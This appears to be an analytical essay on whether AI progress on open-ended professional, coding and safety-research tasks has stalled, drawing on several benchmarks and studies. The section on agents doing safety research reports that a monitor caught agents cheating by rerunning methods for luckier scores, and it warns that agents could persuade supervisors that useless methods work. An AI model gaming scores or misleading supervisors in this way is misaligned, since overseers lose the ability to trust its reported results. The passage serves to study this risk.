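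Both tests consist of professional work without a single right answer, so a lack of objective scoring can't explain why the results were so different. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers types of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Freelance projects more often require video, audio or 3D design, and the Center for AI Safety says agents are still weak at using the software for these. The kind of work seems to have mattered more in late 2025 than whether a program could grade it.

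OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. The Center for AI Safety reports that the grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and that OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. A later version of the test, GDPval-AA, gives models relative ratings. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, which repeats figures from Anthropic, lists 1932 for Fable 5, 1890 for Opus 4.8 and 1769 for GPT-5.5. These relative ratings don't measure how close any of the models is to a professional.

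*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a test of business decisions in Europe, is less favourable to AI. For the test, 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should do. Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. A question counted as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist. Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. Experts answered 33 of the questions themselves and solved 92.4%.

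The design probably exaggerates this gap. The experts met 94.9% of the checklist items on the 33 questions they answered, while Fable 5 met 61.9% across the full test. But the experts had written those questions themselves, so they knew what was on the checklists. A good answer that took a different approach from the question's author would lose marks. On the general rubric the difference was much smaller, 4.33 for the experts and 4.14 for Fable 5. The experts had also revised each question, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the question's checklist. Selecting questions this way will lower other models' scores too.

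There is probably still a real gap between models and experts, since graders preferred the expert's answer to all six models' answers 74% of the time. But EuroExec measured the models only once, so it can't show whether the gap is closing. The difference between two models from the same company, 34.1% for Opus 4.8 and 56.9% for Fable 5, doesn't suggest that progress has stopped.

EuroExec also offers some evidence about writing, where people often suspect that AI is lagging. Of the rubric's five qualities, the models' scores were best for communication and knowledge of local conditions, and worst for reasoning. One might have expected the opposite if AI improved only at checkable skills. But communication here means making a clear and concise recommendation, which is much easier than writing good fiction, and GPT-5.5 did relatively badly even at that.

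Any two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order only about two-thirds of the time. Even so, Arnal and colleagues calculated that 150 questions would have been enough to rank the six models reliably. With two graders each spending about five hours per question, that would take 1,500 hours in total. A large company could do this for an important release, but not for every small change.

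### Code that maintainers would accept

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because people and programs can grade the same work. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to decide whether an AI's solutions to real problems from open-source software projects work. The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts want more than working code. When METR (2025) first compared the two standards, its reviewers also looked for missing documentation, inadequate tests and poor formatting.

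For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%.

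Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than by the tests. Some of the changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. METR points out that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises the code after getting comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

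The stall argument depends more on the rate of improvement than on the size of this gap. METR estimated that scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work than when the tests did, with a standard error of 5.5. For models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap narrowed over time. Progress may therefore have been slower by the maintainers' standard, but the evidence is weak.

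The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code show some of what a pass rate doesn't measure. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more approvals than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, because the code passed the tests and was only badly written. The next model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality.

Sonnet 4.5 was also the newest model that METR tested, and METR's *Notes* up to November 2026 list no repeat of the test with later models. One commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better* thought models improve at coding in occasional jumps, perhaps once a year, but five models aren't enough to distinguish that from steady improvement. Another suspected that maintainers also reject more than half of people's changes at first. Since previously accepted work had an approval rate of only 68%, a second freelancer would probably not match the first on every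 Remote Labor Index project either.

METR has also had trouble measuring how useful AI is to programmers. Its early-2025 trial found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers, which surprised METR. When it tried again, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, since the developers who gain most from AI are likely to be the ones who declined.

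Newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to score what maintainers want. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the score combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers, and that code failing any essential criterion gets zero. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on version 2.0 and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. Models are therefore still improving by maintainers' standards, at least where maintainers have been able to write those standards down.

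### Agents that do safety research

Research judgment is one of the abilities that proponents of the stall argument worry about most. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

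Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. If a model scored $b$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method had closed a fraction

$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

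The best methods reduced all ten behaviours and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each with at least a year of experience and a paper on the relevant behaviour, had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

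The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods for each behaviour, so luck must have raised it somewhat. If each score had a random error of five points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 13 points too high. That would explain only a small part of the 65-point difference on deception.

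The agents seem to have succeeded mainly because they could try many things. Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Good initial judgment apparently made little difference when the agents had a fast, reliable score. It would matter more without such a score, and most models showed little of it on the *TASTE* benchmark.

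Success on these ten behaviours therefore doesn't show that agents could deal with vaguer problems. Before the agents started, people had decided what counted as deception, collected examples and written a way to score them. Some dangerous behaviours may be so new or so rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them. Others might appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. In this study a method took about 30 minutes to train, so the agents could test well over a hundred in two days. If each trial took two days, five agents working in parallel would have five results in that time. Chen and colleagues expect safety to keep improving in such cases, but more slowly than capability.

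Cheating would also be harder to notice on vaguely defined problems. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually, they had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. People recognised this as cheating because they knew what the score was supposed to measure. On a vaguer problem, an agent could persuade its supervisors that a useless method worked, and there might be no later test to correct them.

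An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, shows how hard it is to avoid depending on ground truth. Its agents looked for ways to train a model without ground-truth labels, and for about $18,000 they closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained with such labels. But Anthropic needed the labels to calculate the 97%.

Agents might still help with vaguer problems indirectly. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using them for measurable experiments that improve methods for evaluating AI, such as tools for detecting when a model is deceiving its supervisors. In a further trial, Chen and colleagues moved slightly away from fixed benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, using scores from an AI system that invents new test conversations and judges the replies. After about 60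 hours, the early version scored 65%, close to the released version's 72%. People had still chosen which ten behaviours to look for.

### Where the gains came from

AI may have improved at open-ended work because skills it learned on checkable tasks carried over. If so, models can keep improving at tasks that nobody knows how to score. Another possible explanation is that developers trained models directly on scores from people or rubrics. If rubrics are responsible, someone has to write new ones for each new ability. Or the work may be less open-ended than it looks, and much of the improvement may have come from fixing faults a program could have detected. In that case, progress will slow when few of those faults remain.

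An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train one copy of a model only on mathematics and code with automatic checks, and another on design and writing with rubric scores, using the same amount of computing. People would then compare each copy's work on new projects with the original model's, and record whether a program could find the faults in it. At the Remote Labor Index's grading pace, a grader would need about 56 hours per copy to make enough comparisons to detect a 60% preference. Results for commercial models are much harder to interpret, because developers train them on many kinds of task at once and rarely say exactly which.

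Some evidence suggests that success in mathematics is not enough for success on open-ended tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, yet it completed only 20.8% of the freelance projects, half as many as Fable 5.2. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.5, which completed 6.3% earlier in the year, so some skills may have carried over from mathematics. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 in coding, science, simulated robotics and freelance work at the same time. A general ability may have improved, or Anthropic may have trained the model on all four.

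Chen and colleagues report a more controlled result, though it concerns safety training in small models. When their agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, but it did when they optimised for several different benchmarks of the same behaviour. Skills may therefore be more likely to carry over from varied training than from a large amount of one kind, such as mathematics problems.

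AI also often fails at professional work that can be checked. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* consists of professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, and the top model passes 45.9% of them. Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and Astra 42.6%, about twice their scores on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests differ in many other ways, so checkability may account for only part of this gap.

Training on rubrics can improve open-ended work, as Goel and colleagues found for research plans, but it can also raise rubric scores without making the work better overall. Anthropic reports both a rubric score and a comparative rating for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the rubric score rose from 61.5% to 66.1% and the rating from 1669 to 1785, so the improvement was not limited to the rubric. But Opus 5.5 had a lower rubric score (61.2%) and a higher rating (1800) than Fable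 5.2, so a developer comparing the two by rubric score alone would have picked Fable 5.2.

Obvious faults seem to have caused many of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of the AI's submissions were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A program could detect many of these faults, and a critic agent that opens the files can find more. Graders marked 45.6% of the submissions as poor quality, which is much harder for a program to judge. If models had fixed every other fault without improving quality, the automation rate could have risen to at most about 54%. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, so its score alone can't show that models have become better at design, although the Center for AI Safety's examples show visibly better work from newer models. A score well above 54% would be much stronger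 evidence.
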